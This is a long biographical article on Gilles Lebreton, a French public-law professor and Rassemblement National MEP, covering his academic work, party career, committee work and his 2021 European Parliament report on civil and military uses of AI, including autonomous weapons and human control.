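# Gilles Lebreton: French public law professor, Rassemblement National MEP and author of a European Parliament report on AI

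## Who is Gilles Lebreton, and how did a scholar of public liberties come to join the Front National?

Gilles Lebreton (born in Brest on 11 October 1958) is a French professor of public law and a right-wing nationalist politician. He joined the University of Le Havre in 1990, wrote textbooks on administrative law and public liberties, and became an adviser to Marine Le Pen in 2011. He sat in the European Parliament from July 2014 to July 2024 and wrote a report on the civil and military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), which Parliament adopted on 20 January 2021.

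Lebreton's party was the Front National (FN), which Jean-Marie Le Pen led from its foundation in 1972 until his daughter Marine took over in January 2011. She renamed it the Rassemblement National (RN) in June 2018. Voters across the European Union elect the European Parliament every five years, and its members (MEPs) spend much of their time amending and voting on laws that the European Commission proposes. They sit in political groups, which are alliances of MEPs from several countries, and the groups share out committee seats, reports and speaking time. In his first term Lebreton belonged to the group Europe of Nations and Freedom (ENF) and to the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), according to Mouvement Européen's *Bilan du mandat 2014* (2019). Committees do the detailed work before the full Parliament votes. For each text a committee names a rapporteur, who drafts the report and steers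 it to a vote, and the other groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the work and negotiate changes. Lebreton's AI report was an own-initiative report, which Parliament can write when there is no legislative proposal and which leads to a non-binding resolution.

### An academic career at Le Havre

Lebreton earned a doctorate in public law, which governs the state and its dealings with individuals, from the University of Paris II in 1987. He earned a second doctorate, in philosophy, from Paris IV in 1988. The titles of the two theses are unconfirmed.

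English-language biographies call Lebreton an "associate professor", probably a mistranslation of *agrégé*, someone who has passed the competitive examination that leads to a full chair in a French law faculty. Bottini, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Le Havre between 2001 and 2006 on how criminal law treats public decision-makers, lists Lebreton as supervisor, with the title *professeur de droit public*, the senior rank.

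Biographies say Lebreton was dean "of the university" from 1995 to 2000, but presidents run French universities and deans run faculties. He was very likely dean of Le Havre's Faculty of International Affairs, where all the university's lawyers worked. *Pierre Chabal, New Director of the LexFEIM Research Centre*, a notice by Zemiac on the university's website, calls him "Dean G. Lebreton" without naming a faculty. It gives the same title to Michel Bruno, who was dean of the Faculty of International Affairs.

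The research group he directed is much better documented, because AERES, the French agency that then evaluated research units, sent six legal scholars to inspect it on 24 November 2010. The group, GREDFIC, covered fundamental, international and comparative law and included every lawyer and political scientist at the university. Lebreton had run it since 2000, first as provisional administrator and then, from 2001, as elected director (AERES, 2010). University rules limited directors to three four-year terms, so he could have stayed until September 2013. According to biographies, he resigned in 2011 because of his appointment with Marine Le Pen, and his colleagues later elected him twice to chair the law section, from 2013 to 2017. The early departure is consistent with the dates, but neither the motive nor the later elections have been confirmed.

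The inspectors found that the group was productive but had little money. It had 26 permanent academics and 31 doctoral students, two of whom had funding, and it produced about 150 publications a year. The inspectors gave it an A for research quality and a B overall, at a time when more than half of the units in the humanities and social sciences scored A or better.

Most French centres that work on human rights look to European and international law. The GREDFIC, which Lebreton directed, chose to study how fundamental rights developed inside France. According to AERES, the purpose was to bring out what was specifically French and where France resisted the internationalisation of rights. This focus may foreshadow Lebreton's later place in a party hostile to the European Union, though one can study resistance without recommending it, and the group also held conferences in Brazil and Germany.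 The inspectors' main complaint was that the group's work was scattered. They thought that "a certain doctrinal stance" would make it more visible, which suggests that Lebreton had not turned the laboratory into a school of thought.

By the time he entered politics in earnest, Lebreton was an established expert on the limits of state power over the individual. The law committee of the French Senate had heard him in 2004 on the bill to create an anti-discrimination authority, the HALDE, and in 2008 on *rétention de sûreté*, which allows the state to keep certain offenders locked up after they have served their sentence if it judges them still dangerous. In 2010 it heard him on the bill for a Defender of Rights, a national ombudsman.

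### Public liberties and emergency powers

*Libertés publiques* is the traditional French name for freedoms that the state recognises and protects by law, and for the university course about them. According to a guide in the catalogue of the Institut de France, these freedoms reflect a balance between what individuals want and what life in common requires. The term presents the state as both a threat to freedom and its guarantor. "Human rights" and "fundamental rights" instead suggest claims that a person holds against any state, and that a constitutional or European judge may enforce against a national parliament. French law schools were moving towards this second vocabulary while Lebreton was writing. Champeil (2010) lists the competing manuals of the period, whose titles are divided between "public liberties", "human rights" and "fundamental freedoms". Lebreton's manual, *Libertés publiques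 et droits de l'homme*, is on the list and combines the first two terms.

In *Libertés publiques et droits de l'Homme*, Lebreton (2008) synthesised the law governing public liberties in France over 569 pages. He drew on European sources and on French ones, above all the case law of the Conseil constitutionnel (the court that reviews statutes against the constitution). This eighth edition went on sale in December 2008, and library catalogues list it as Lebreton (2009).

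His other textbook, *Droit administratif général*, covers the rules governing public authorities and how citizens can challenge those authorities in court. It came out in two volumes in 1996 and was still in print in 2021, as a single 622-page volume, when he had been an MEP for seven years.

The collective volumes on the "fundamental rights of the human person" grew out of a conference that the GREDFIC held every two years. The early ones were chronicles. The first, published in 1998, covered 1995 and 1996, and the next covered 1997 and 1998. Later titles were more pointed, adding *Valeurs républicaines* ("republican values") in 2006 and *Crises sociales* in 2009, followed by *Sarkozysme et droits fondamentaux de la personne humaine* in 2011 and *Crises d'identité* in 2014. AERES thought it original to set fundamental rights against republican values, but remarked that such values are hard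 to grasp. It gave its warmest praise to *L'Autorité* (2008), which Lebreton edited with Jean Foyer and Catherine Puigelier. The inspectors thought hardly anyone had studied the idea of authority in depth since Alexandre Kojève and Hannah Arendt.

The volume on Sarkozyism, named after Nicolas Sarkozy, the conservative president of France from 2007 to 2012, was the longest of the series at 338 pages. It appeared in the year Lebreton went to work for one of Sarkozy's opponents. Because each volume collects work by many contributors, the series is much better evidence of what he thought worth discussing than of his own conclusions.

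Lebreton made an argument of his own about emergency powers in October 2007, at a two-day University of Caen conference on exceptional powers and fundamental rights. Lochak (2008) summed up the proceedings in *Pouvoirs exceptionnels et droits fondamentaux*. The speakers had trouble with the word "exceptional". Jurists apply it to powers that go beyond the ordinary law, but that definition adds little to the intuition that some rule is being set aside. Lebreton proposed distinguishing two situations that the definition combines.

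One is urgency, when the authorities face something that cannot wait and may therefore derogate from rules written for normal times. An official may, for instance, skip a consultation that would take weeks, but the rule stays in force. The other is *salut public*, the safety or salvation of the nation. It justifies a much deeper departure from the rules, which Lochak calls a real upheaval of legality. In France the phrase is associated with the Committee of Public Safety, which governed during the Terror of 1793 and 1794, and Lebreton evidently had that precedent in mind at some point. Solome's work on the state of emergency quotes a line from *Quatrevingt-treize*, Victor Hugo's novel about 1793, and takes it from Lebreton's article on how the state of siege (a regime that hands police powers to the army) infringes fundamental rights.

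The distinction matters in practice for liberties. A derogation presupposes a rule, so a court can ask whether there was really no time to follow that rule and whether the authorities took more latitude than they needed. Once the legal order has been overturned, a judge has much less law by which to assess the government's conduct.

Lochak accepted the distinction and concluded only that "exceptional powers" covers very different cases. But her own examples make the distinction look fragile. French law had stretched urgency well past its plain meaning. The state of emergency, *état d'urgence*, gives the government wide powers in a grave situation, whether or not it has to act fast. In deportation cases the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, allowed ministers to plead "absolute urgency" and bypass the expulsion commission even when the foreigner was already in detention. In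 both cases the gravity of the threat had replaced the shortage of time as the justification, which brings the milder of Lebreton's two situations closer to the drastic one.

Lebreton's classification also has difficulty with duration. It sorts powers by how far they break with ordinary law, and a small derogation that never ends does not fit comfortably on either side. Another speaker, François Saint-Bonnet, wanted to keep the word "exception" for a brief response to a particular peril. Lochak thought he was right in theory but that experience had refuted him. Parliament gave the police new search powers in November 2001 as a temporary answer to terrorism, then cut the link with terrorism and made them permanent in March 2003. Lochak's summary leaves unclear whether Lebreton regarded *salut public* as a legitimate ground for suspending rights or as a fact about how states behave.

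### From sovereigntism to Marine Le Pen

Before joining the FN, Lebreton supported two other movements, first one on the right and then one on the left. In 2000 he joined the Rally for France, which Charles Pasqua, a Gaullist former interior minister, had founded the year before to fight European integration. In 2002 he campaigned for Jean-Pierre Chevènement, a former Socialist minister who ran for president on much the same issue. Both movements were sovereigntist, meaning they wanted final authority over laws, money and borders to stay with the nation rather than pass to Brussels.

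Chevènement won about 5 per cent of the vote, and Lebreton later described the campaign as a disappointment. He said Chevènement gave up the Gaullist stance that had drawn voters from the right, and so lost them. In Lebreton's view, a left-wing sovereigntist movement had to break with the Socialists, whom he called federalist, but Chevènement "didn't cross the Rubicon". Lebreton criticised Chevènement's nerve and strategy but not his aim. By this account, he seems to have moved to Le Pen because he wanted someone who would take the same idea further, more than because his views had changed.

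Lebreton became Marine Le Pen's adviser on higher education in October 2011, nine months after she took over the FN. He first joined an allied party, the small sovereigntist SIEL, in 2012, and was its vice-president from April 2013. SIEL and the FN ran candidates together under the label Rassemblement bleu Marine, a pun on the French for navy blue and Le Pen's first name. Lebreton stood under that label in the 2012 legislative elections and lost. In March 2014 he won a seat on the town council of Montivilliers, just outside Le Havre.

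For the European election two months later, he headed the list in the West constituency, which covered Brittany, the Pays de la Loire and Poitou-Charentes. He was born in that region, but Le Havre was in the North-West constituency, where Le Pen led the list. The Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Liste Bleu Marine* (2014) lists him first of eighteen candidates, under the slogan "No to Brussels, yes to France".

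### The Carl Schmitt passage

On 17 May 2014, eight days before the vote, the Breton newspaper *Le Télégramme* published an article whose headline translates as "When Gilles Lebreton criticised the FN". It concerned a passage in the 2008 edition of *Libertés publiques et droits de l'homme* in which Lebreton regretted that some Front National leaders quoted Carl Schmitt, whose thought he called a "danger to public freedoms" and a "philosophy of exclusion".

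Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German constitutional lawyer, one of the most gifted of his generation, who joined the Nazi party in 1933. The following year, after Hitler had political rivals murdered without trial, Schmitt published an article defending the killings as an act of justice by the leader. He wrote most of his theoretical work in the decade before he joined the party. In *Political Theology* (1922), he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning whoever can suspend the normal law. In *The Concept of the Political* (first published in 1927), he argued that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, and that a people exists politically only as long as it can tell the two apart. He also held that democracy needs a homogeneous people and must, if necessary, remove what is foreign to it.

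It is easy to see why the author of a textbook on liberties would object. If a people defines itself by its enemies, then the rights of anyone it places on the wrong side are worth little, and "philosophy of exclusion" is a fair name for that. The doctrine of the exception also goes to the heart of Lebreton's own subject. Only a year earlier, at Caen, he had been separating limited departures from the law from its wholesale upheaval, and in Schmitt's theory the sovereign may pass from one to the other at will. (Lebreton was not averse to every thinker with a Nazi past: his AI report would quote Martin Heidegger.)

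The passage was awkward for a candidate. Lebreton, a specialist, had published this considered judgement of the party's leaders in a manual for law students less than three years before he took his first post with Le Pen, and he now needed the party's voters. It was also not clear that the party had dropped exclusion from its programme. *The Front national in the 2014 European Elections*, a scholarly analysis of that campaign, describes a platform that combined left-wing economic protectionism with positions it calls xenophobic and "ethno-pluralist". Ethno-pluralism is the doctrine that peoples have distinct cultures and that each should keep to its own territory. Even if the party had stopped quoting Schmitt, it could still draw the line between insiders and outsiders that Lebreton had warned about.

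Lebreton answered that the FN "has evolved considerably in recent years" and had given up its references to Schmitt. The timing supports him, since he wrote the passage when Jean-Marie Le Pen led the party and went to work for it only after the leadership had changed. His printed objection was also narrow. It concerned certain leaders and one author they liked to cite, so if they had stopped citing him, it no longer applied. Nor did Lebreton try to rehabilitate Schmitt, which would have been an easier way to please the party's older ideologues. He treated dropping the reference as an improvement. He left open how much the party had changed its ideas and how much only its choice of quotations, and the description of the 2014 platform weakens his case on that point.

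Voters in the West elected Lebreton to the European Parliament on 25 May 2014 despite the article. In November he left SIEL, and on 1 December he joined the political bureau of the Front National, three years after he began advising its president.

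## What did he do in the European Parliament between 2014 and 2024?

Lebreton took his seat on 1 July 2014 as a non-attached member, meaning he belonged to no political group. Parliament's rules at the time required a group to have at least 25 members from at least seven EU countries. The FN had won 24 seats, but Le Pen and her main allies, the Dutch Party for Freedom and Italy's Northern League, could not find partners in enough countries. They formed the ENF in June 2015, after recruiting two Polish members and a British one whom the UK Independence Party had expelled. Lebreton belonged to the ENF until July 2019, then sat with its larger successor, Identity and Democracy (ID), until his mandate ended in July 2024. Some online biographies still call him a sitting MEP.

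A party without a group loses money, speaking time in debates and the chance to hold offices, according to Ripoll Servent (2019) in *The European Parliament after the 2019 Elections*. The ENF gave Lebreton a claim to all of these, but mainstream groups treated its members as outsiders and generally kept them out of legislative work. ENF members also contributed a good deal to their own exclusion. Officials who negotiated laws in those years described them as noisy in the chamber and mostly absent from the meetings that settled the text.

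### Party offices and the "simplified treaty"

Lebreton also rose within his party during this period. He joined the FN's political bureau in December 2014 and a month later became one of the party's territorial delegates in the West, the constituency that had elected him. He sat on the strategic council for Marine Le Pen's 2017 presidential campaign, in which she promised a referendum on leaving the EU. She lost the run-off to Emmanuel Macron that May, and the party began to rethink its position on Europe.

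That autumn Lebreton coordinated a small committee that drafted a "simplified treaty" as an alternative to the European Union. The party presented it as a middle way between keeping the EU unchanged and nations turning in on themselves. The draft's provisions are unclear, including which powers it would have returned to national governments and whether any common court or parliament would have survived. Lebreton had faulted Chevènement for not crossing the Rubicon, so a middle way was a rather cautious project for him. It did fit the party's direction, since by the 2019 European election the party no longer campaigned to leave the EU.

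In February 2018 Lebreton succeeded Édouard Ferrand as head of the FN's delegation, the party's MEPs within the group. He was eleventh on the party's list for the 2019 European election. France had by then replaced its regional constituencies with a single national one, and the RN won more than twenty seats, so eleventh place was safe. By June 2024 Jean-Paul Garraud chaired the delegation, according to Euronews (2024).

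### How the Legal Affairs Committee shares out its work

Lebreton sat on the legal affairs committee (JURI) throughout. In his first term he was also a substitute on the civil liberties committee. In his second he joined the agriculture committee and was a substitute on constitutional affairs. JURI deals with civil and commercial law, intellectual property and the interpretation of EU and international law. It also advises Parliament on its own legal affairs, including lawsuits and the immunity of MEPs. At a meeting in July 2019, it discussed whether Parliament should intervene in two court cases, one about lead paint pigments and the other about an EU agreement with Morocco.

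Each political group appoints a coordinator, who guides its line in the committee, and the coordinators meet in private to decide who will write which report. Each group receives points based on its size and spends them on the reports it wants. The European Parliament's *Minutes Meeting of 24 July 2019* (2019) record that JURI's coordinators gave points to the groups but none to non-attached members, who could only express an interest and wait for a case-by-case decision. By then Lebreton belonged to a group, ID. He was its coordinator, according to Agence Europe's *Updated list of political group coordinators in European Parliament's parliamentary committees*, and so took part in the bargaining.

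### The cordon sanitaire

Lebreton had hoped to chair JURI. Parliament divides committee chairs among the groups by the D'Hondt method, which divides each group's number of seats by one, two, three and so on, and allots posts in order of the results, from highest to lowest. With 73 MEPs, ID was the fifth-largest group, one seat behind the Greens. A provisional document from June 2019 gave it the chairs of the agriculture committee and JURI, according to Agence Europe's *Distribution of parliamentary committees, a cordon sanitaire could be prepared against*. ID nominated Lebreton to chair JURI.

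However, D'Hondt determines only which group may nominate a candidate. The committee's members must still elect the nominee, and under the cordon sanitaire, an informal agreement, the other groups vote down far-right candidates. On 10 July 2019 both committees rejected ID's nominees. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs apply cordon sanitaire against Identity and Democracy political group*, they did so despite promises to judge each case separately and despite the candidates' profiles. JURI elected Lucy Nethsingha, a British liberal, even though Brexit was likely to cut her term short.

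Lebreton's opponents mainly argued that a far-right chair would defeat the committee's purpose. JURI handles questions about the rule of law and decides whether to recommend lifting an MEP's immunity, and far-right members, including Marine Le Pen, had often faced requests to lift theirs. József Szájer of Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, presided over the first meeting and replied that the committee's own respect for rules was at stake. "We have worked with those rules for 40 years", he said, warning of unforeseeable consequences if they broke them.

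Szájer had a point about consistency. Raffaele Stancanelli of Fratelli d'Italia, another party of the populist right, easily became a vice-chair of the same committee because his party sat in a different group. Ripoll Servent concludes that the cordon often signals disapproval of particular groups or parties and does not systematically isolate the far right. She thinks it has kept hard Eurosceptics in check over the years but also helps them portray the EU as an elite project that shuts out dissent. Two weeks after the vote, Lebreton cast the only vote against giving Nethsingha a mandate to act for JURI on the EU's 2020 budget.

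Lebreton wrote reports despite the cordon. Parltrack's *9 Reports of Gilles LEBRETON*, compiled from Parliament's public data, lists nine between January 2021 and April 2024, all for JURI, including the report on AI. Mouvement Européen lists five others from his first term, all on immunity, which brings the total to at least fourteen. He took charge of legislation only in his second term. It is hard to tell how much this was because he had been excluded in the first term or had chosen not to take part, since the ENF had shown so little interest in negotiating.

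### Immunity cases and a convention on child abduction

Ten of the fourteen reports concerned the immunity of other MEPs. *The immunity of Members of the European Parliament* (Raffaelli and Sy, 2014) describes two kinds of immunity. The first covers opinions MEPs express and votes they cast as part of their job. It is absolute, it continues after they leave office, and Parliament cannot lift it. The second protects MEPs from arrest and prosecution while they hold office, including for things they did before their election. In their own country, they have the same protection as members of the national parliament, which in some countries is none. Parliament can waive the second immunity when a national authority asks it to.

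The rapporteur in such a case assesses whether the conduct falls under the absolute protection and, if it does not, whether there is reason to think that the prosecution is politically motivated, which lawyers call *fumus persecutionis*. If there is no sign of that, Parliament generally lifts the immunity. The rapporteur does not judge whether the MEP is guilty. This legal work is close to the subject Lebreton had taught for decades, the protection of individuals against the misuse of public power.

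As rapporteur, he handled immunity cases involving MEPs from several parties. In the first term they included Sotirios Zarianopoulos, a Greek communist, and Bolesław Piecha, a Polish conservative. In the second they were four social democrats and a liberal: Elena Yoncheva of Bulgaria, the former Polish prime minister Włodzimierz Cimoszewicz, the Latvians Nils Ušakovs and Andris Ameriks, and Anna Júlia Donáth of Hungary. Yet the committee's role in immunity cases was one of the reasons for refusing him the chair. His colleagues evidently saw less danger in a rapporteur, whose draft they could amend or reject, than in a chair who would run the committee.

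In November 2021 he reported on whether EU countries should accept the Philippines' accession to the 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction. Under this treaty, if one parent takes a child abroad in breach of the other's custody rights, the courts there should normally return the child promptly and leave custody to the courts of the child's home country. When a new country joins, the treaty applies only between it and the states that accept its accession. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that member states could no longer accept accessions on their own authority, so the Council, which represents their governments, had to authorise them. The matter was routine, though a sovereigntist might well have objected in principle to requiring this authorisation.

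### The designs directive

The most substantial law Lebreton handled concerned industrial designs. A design right protects how a product looks, not how it works. In 2022 the Commission proposed recasting the EU's 1998 directive on designs, which means replacing a law and its amendments with a single new text. Lebreton was rapporteur for the directive, which governs national design rights, and for a companion regulation on the separate EU-wide right.

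Under the directive, a design must be new and have individual character, and registration lasts five years, renewable up to a total of 25. The recast also had to deal with 3D printing, which lets someone copy a protected object from a digital file without handling the original. According to one amendment tabled in committee, creating, downloading or sharing such a file to make infringing copies should require the right holder's permission.

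The hardest question was how to treat spare parts. A replacement for a car's dented front wing must have exactly the same shape as the original, so a carmaker with a design right in that shape can stop independent firms from selling a matching wing. The 1998 directive had let each country keep its own rule on this, so a part that was legal in one country could infringe a design right in another. The Commission proposed an EU-wide "repair clause" under which design rights would no longer cover a part used only to restore a product's original appearance.

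Lebreton worked on the text with shadow rapporteurs from five other groups, from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) to the Left. JURI tabled its report on 30 October 2023. According to Parltrack, the committee backed the repair clause but proposed three changes. It wanted the part's maker to give a name, a postal address and, where appropriate, a phone number or e-mail address. It also wanted the law to presume that a part was for repair, so that sellers would not have to prove it. The committee accepted that countries which still protected spare parts could continue to do so for ten years, but proposed letting them choose a shorter period of at least three.

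Parliament then had to reach a deal with the Council. The final law requires sellers to tell consumers clearly who made the part and what its commercial origin is, so they can choose between competing products. Makers and sellers do not have to guarantee that buyers will use the part for a repair, which addresses much the same concern as the committee's presumption. The transition period fell from ten years to eight. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons expected independent parts suppliers to welcome this change, though he thought the compromise would have critics on both sides. Countries may also refuse to register designs that reproduce national cultural heritage, such as a region's traditional costume. It is not clear who proposed that provision, though it would suit a nationalist rapporteur.

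In March 2024 Parliament approved the directive by 455 votes to 7, with 68 abstentions. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, after Lebreton had left Parliament, and governments have until 9 December 2027 to write it into national law. In countries that protected spare parts before the directive took effect, existing designs keep that protection until 9 December 2032.

Lebreton's own influence on the outcome is difficult to isolate, because a rapporteur negotiates for the committee and within the limits it has set. The vote does show that he could complete a file with almost no opposition. The directive brought national laws closer together and extended the single market to spare parts, which his party disliked in principle. He seems to have kept his objections to the EU separate from improving one of its laws. The subject made that easier, as large groups tend to keep the files they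 consider politically important away from hard Eurosceptics.

### Digital files, attendance and speeches

Lebreton followed a much wider range of subjects as a shadow rapporteur. In his first term these included privacy in electronic communications, the protection of whistleblowers and the creation of a European public prosecutor. Parltrack's *20 Shadow reports of Gilles LEBRETON* covers mainly the second term. The digital files include JURI's 2020 recommendations for a Digital Services Act, on the duties of online platforms, and the inquiry into governments' use of Pegasus, a spyware program that takes over mobile phones. He also followed the report on an ethical framework for AI by Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish socialist, which the committee tabled in October 2020, three months before Lebreton's own report. García del Blanco later shadowed Lebreton on designs. These lists show which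 files Lebreton was responsible for following, but not how often he attended the meetings or whether anyone took up his suggestions.

Mouvement Européen found that, up to December 2018, Lebreton had taken part in 94.73 per cent of votes, which placed him 23rd among France's 74 MEPs, and had made 722 interventions in plenary. His participation rate is good evidence that he turned up, and it sets him apart from Eurosceptics who treated the Parliament mainly as a source of income, but it doesn't show how he voted or whether his vote made a difference.

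The second number works out at more than thirteen interventions a month, far more than a member could deliver as speeches when groups limit speaking time. Most were probably written statements explaining a vote, which MEPs can submit in large numbers. These record a position that voters can check, but they come too late to change the text. He did far more lawmaking on a single file such as the designs directive, even though it counts as only one report.

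### After July 2024

Little is publicly documented about what Lebreton has done since he left Parliament. His former colleagues joined a new group, Patriots for Europe, alongside Orbán's Fidesz, and the cordon that had cost him the JURI chair has weakened. The Patriots won the post of rapporteur on the EU's 2040 climate target, which SWP's *The Creeping Integration of Far-right Parties in Europe* treats as a sign that the group is moving from opposition in principle towards taking part in policymaking. In May 2026 seven EPP members voted to give the Patriots a report in the constitutional affairs committee, and Magenta (2026) wrote that the cordon now seemed destined to disappear.

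## What did he argue about AI, and how much of it survived in the report?

In January 2020 JURI made Lebreton rapporteur for a report on AI and international law. Its official title covered civil and military uses of AI and "state authority outside the scope of criminal justice". Also in JURI, García del Blanco was writing on ethics, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss on liability for damage, and the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné on intellectual property. eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* also lists a report on AI in criminal law by the Romanian socialist Tudor Ciuhodaru, which probably explains why Lebreton's title excluded that subject. The Commission had published a white paper on AI in February, and Parliament wanted to influence the law that would follow.

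### The working document of April 2020

On 29 April 2020, Lebreton set out his position in a working document, a preliminary paper that a rapporteur can circulate before drafting a report. It dealt with military AI, which he thought the Commission had left out of its work. In September 2018, Parliament had called for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapon systems, or "killer robots". Lebreton thought such a treaty was unlikely, given the positions of the major military powers. A group of government experts was already discussing these weapons at the United Nations. According to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*, he wrote that if Parliament wanted to influence that group, it should offer "constructive proposals to regulate the use of these systems".

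His forecast was reasonable. The experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. The French government took a similar view in a written answer to a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale. It argued that opening negotiations on a ban at once would be the wrong response, because countries had not agreed on a definition of the weapons and the treaty would not work. Lebreton's forecast has not been proved wrong since. In June 2026 a committee of the Assemblée nationale adopted a draft resolution that still asked the EU to promote a binding treaty.

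But the recommendation does not follow from the forecast. The deputy who had questioned the French government pointed to France's earlier support for banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 mine treaty, yet the treaty did much to discredit the weapon. Supporters of a ban could also object that rules on using LAWS make it seem acceptable to have them, and that powers unwilling to accept a ban may not accept strict rules either. Lebreton's best reply is that armies might adopt at least some rules of use, while a resolution that every military power ignores would protect nobody.

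### From 27 paragraphs to 96

JURI postponed its discussion of the working document in May and held it on 16 June. In the explanatory statement to the final report, *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Lebreton (2021) recalls that several members asked him to deal with state authority outside the military field as well. This was already part of his task, since state authority had been in the title from the start. He chose health and justice, which he considered especially sensitive. Some members also wanted a passage on private international law, the rules that determine which country's courts and laws apply to a cross-border dispute.

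Lebreton's draft is dated 14 July 2020 in the European Parliament's procedure file, *Artificial intelligence*. The European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2020) shows that committee members had tabled 135 amendments by 15 September. Marcos Ros Sempere, a Spanish socialist and one of the shadow rapporteurs, signed 57 of them. Since an amendment reproduces the passage it would change, Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Marcos ROS SEMPERE related to 2020/2013(INI)* preserves much of Lebreton's original text. The last substantive paragraph of his draft was number 27, while the final report has 96 paragraphs.

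| Subject | Lebreton's draft, July 2020 | Final report, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Required for all military uses of AI (2) | Required for military and civil uses, and must be "meaningful" (3) |
| Definition of LAWS | Weapons able to identify a target and decide to attack it without human intervention (8) | Weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets (27) |
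| When LAWS are lawful | Only if a human can take over command at any time (9) | The same, and only as a last resort (34) |
| Authorisation of LAWS | Detailed procedures, fixed in advance and open to the public or at least to parliament (10) | Unchanged (37) |
| European Defence Fund | Finances military AI research, even on LAWS (14) | No money for LAWS without meaningful human control (41) |
| Private technology firms | Must not challenge or usurp the authority of the state (16) | Kept, with foreign data and foreign ownership added (51) |
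| Medicine | AI must respect the Hippocratic Oath (21) | Kept, and doctors may depart from the AI's answer (65) |
| Justice | Judges may depart from the AI's answer (23) | Public officials may do so (73) |

Much of the additional military text came from the foreign affairs committee, whose rapporteur was the Estonian liberal Urmas Paet. Three amendments that MEPs tabled there, which Parltrack reproduces, closely match final paragraphs 19, 20 and 49. They concern a UN group on how states behave in cyberspace, worldwide negotiations on controlling AI weapons, and support for the UN experts on LAWS. Another eleven paragraphs deal with transport, which Lebreton's draft seems to have discussed only in relation to self-driving cars.

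Some parts of the report don't fit together. Paragraph 7 asks AI researchers to build "this principle" into military systems, but paragraph 6 contains no principle that could be built into them. In the foreign affairs committee's draft, "this principle" referred to the Martens clause, a rule from 1899 under which the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience protect people in war even where no treaty does. The clause is now in paragraph 15.

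A similar slip affects one of Lebreton's own provisions. Under paragraph 58, people affected by a public authority's AI-based decision should promptly receive the information mentioned in the preceding paragraph, but that paragraph is about cybersecurity. In his draft, the preceding paragraph entitled people to know that they could ask to deal with a professional. The committee removed that paragraph but kept the reference to it.

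### What the report asks for

Under paragraph 3, a person must at all times be able to correct, halt or disable an AI system that behaves unexpectedly or that an outsider has attacked or acquired. Lebreton wrote the core of this requirement for military systems, and Ros Sempere proposed extending it to civil ones. Paragraph 26 adds that military operators must fully understand the situation and be able to notice when it changes, so that they know when to intervene.

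If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the commander may blame the software and the programmer may blame the commander. Paragraph 8 rejects such evasion by requiring that humans keep ultimate responsibility and that the person responsible for a decision be identifiable. Lebreton's draft similarly required the decision process to be traceable. Neither version settles which person is responsible for what, which is the difficult part in practice.

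The committee also tightened Lebreton's rule on proportionality, the requirement in the law of war that the means used in an attack be balanced against its aim. His draft appears to have allowed a human either to make this assessment or to expressly approve it. Under paragraph 25 of the final report, a human must always make the assessment. The change matters because an officer who approves a machine's estimate under time pressure may add little judgment of their own.

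Lebreton's own wording survives most clearly in paragraph 37, on authorisation. It allows states to use LAWS only in clearly defined cases and under procedures they have set out in detail beforehand. States must make the texts available to the public, or at least to their national parliament. Ros Sempere tried to delete all of this and failed. It is a public lawyer's provision, since it treats an autonomous weapon like any other dangerous state power, which needs a legal basis and some outside scrutiny.

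Paragraph 40 would prohibit making LAWS look human, so that nobody mistakes a robot for a person and, say, tries to surrender to it. Paragraph 39 would add LAWS to the weapons covered by the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, to stop them spreading unchecked. Both paragraphs are very probably Lebreton's. They come right after a paragraph that was number 11 in his draft, and the draft also had two paragraphs between number 11 and the part on the European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research.

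He lost outright on the Defence Fund. In his draft, he wrote that the Fund was meant to finance innovative military research, "even when [it concerns] LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems), and suggested reminding companies that the money did not excuse them from following the rules on use. In the final text, Parliament welcomes its agreement with the Council to deny funding to lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control.

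Of the paragraphs on civil matters, paragraph 51 is closest to his political convictions. Under it, member states must ensure that powerful private groups do not use their possession of the most advanced AI to challenge the authority of the state, let alone replace it. The English version of his draft seems to have omitted the word "not", which turned the sentence into a request that governments let technology companies usurp their authority. Ros Sempere tabled one amendment that restored the word and another that deleted the whole paragraph. Under the final version, states should also depend less on foreign data, without seriously distorting the market, and companies that belong to a non-EU country are singled out. Lebreton's original idea survived intact, including its placing of the duty on national governments rather than Brussels.

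The provisions on doctors and judges come partly from Lebreton's draft and partly from the committee. His draft gave judges the right to depart from the AI's suggestion when the details of a case required it. For medicine, he had asked only for equal treatment, respect for the relationship between patient and doctor, and compliance with the Hippocratic Oath. The committee added that doctors must always have the possibility and the responsibility to depart from the AI's answer. It also adopted Ros Sempere's idea of applying the general rule to any public official, not just judges. Paragraph 73 now protects that official's right to decide personally and states that judges can never escape their final responsibility. Paragraph 89 separately allows judges to reject the AI's solution in private international law.

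Lebreton wrote in his draft that AI helped judges reach decisions that were quicker, more rational and more faithful to the law. This survives in paragraph 67, although Ros Sempere wanted to delete it. But if AI is more rational, a judge who overrules it will have to justify doing so, while one who follows it may not. A formal right to depart from the AI's answer does little to relieve that pressure. Paragraph 92 helps somewhat, because it obliges judicial authorities to give reasons for their decisions when they use evidence from AI.

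### Does the report ban autonomous weapons or regulate them?

The report appears both to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and to set rules for them. Paragraph 27 recalls Parliament's request for negotiations on a ban and defines LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. Paragraph 29 calls for a ban on "killer robots". Yet paragraph 34 makes LAWS lawful as a last resort under strict human control, and paragraph 37 regulates their authorisation. Taken literally, the report permits weapons without meaningful human control only if they are under strict human control. No weapon could meet that condition, so paragraph 37 would have nothing to regulate.

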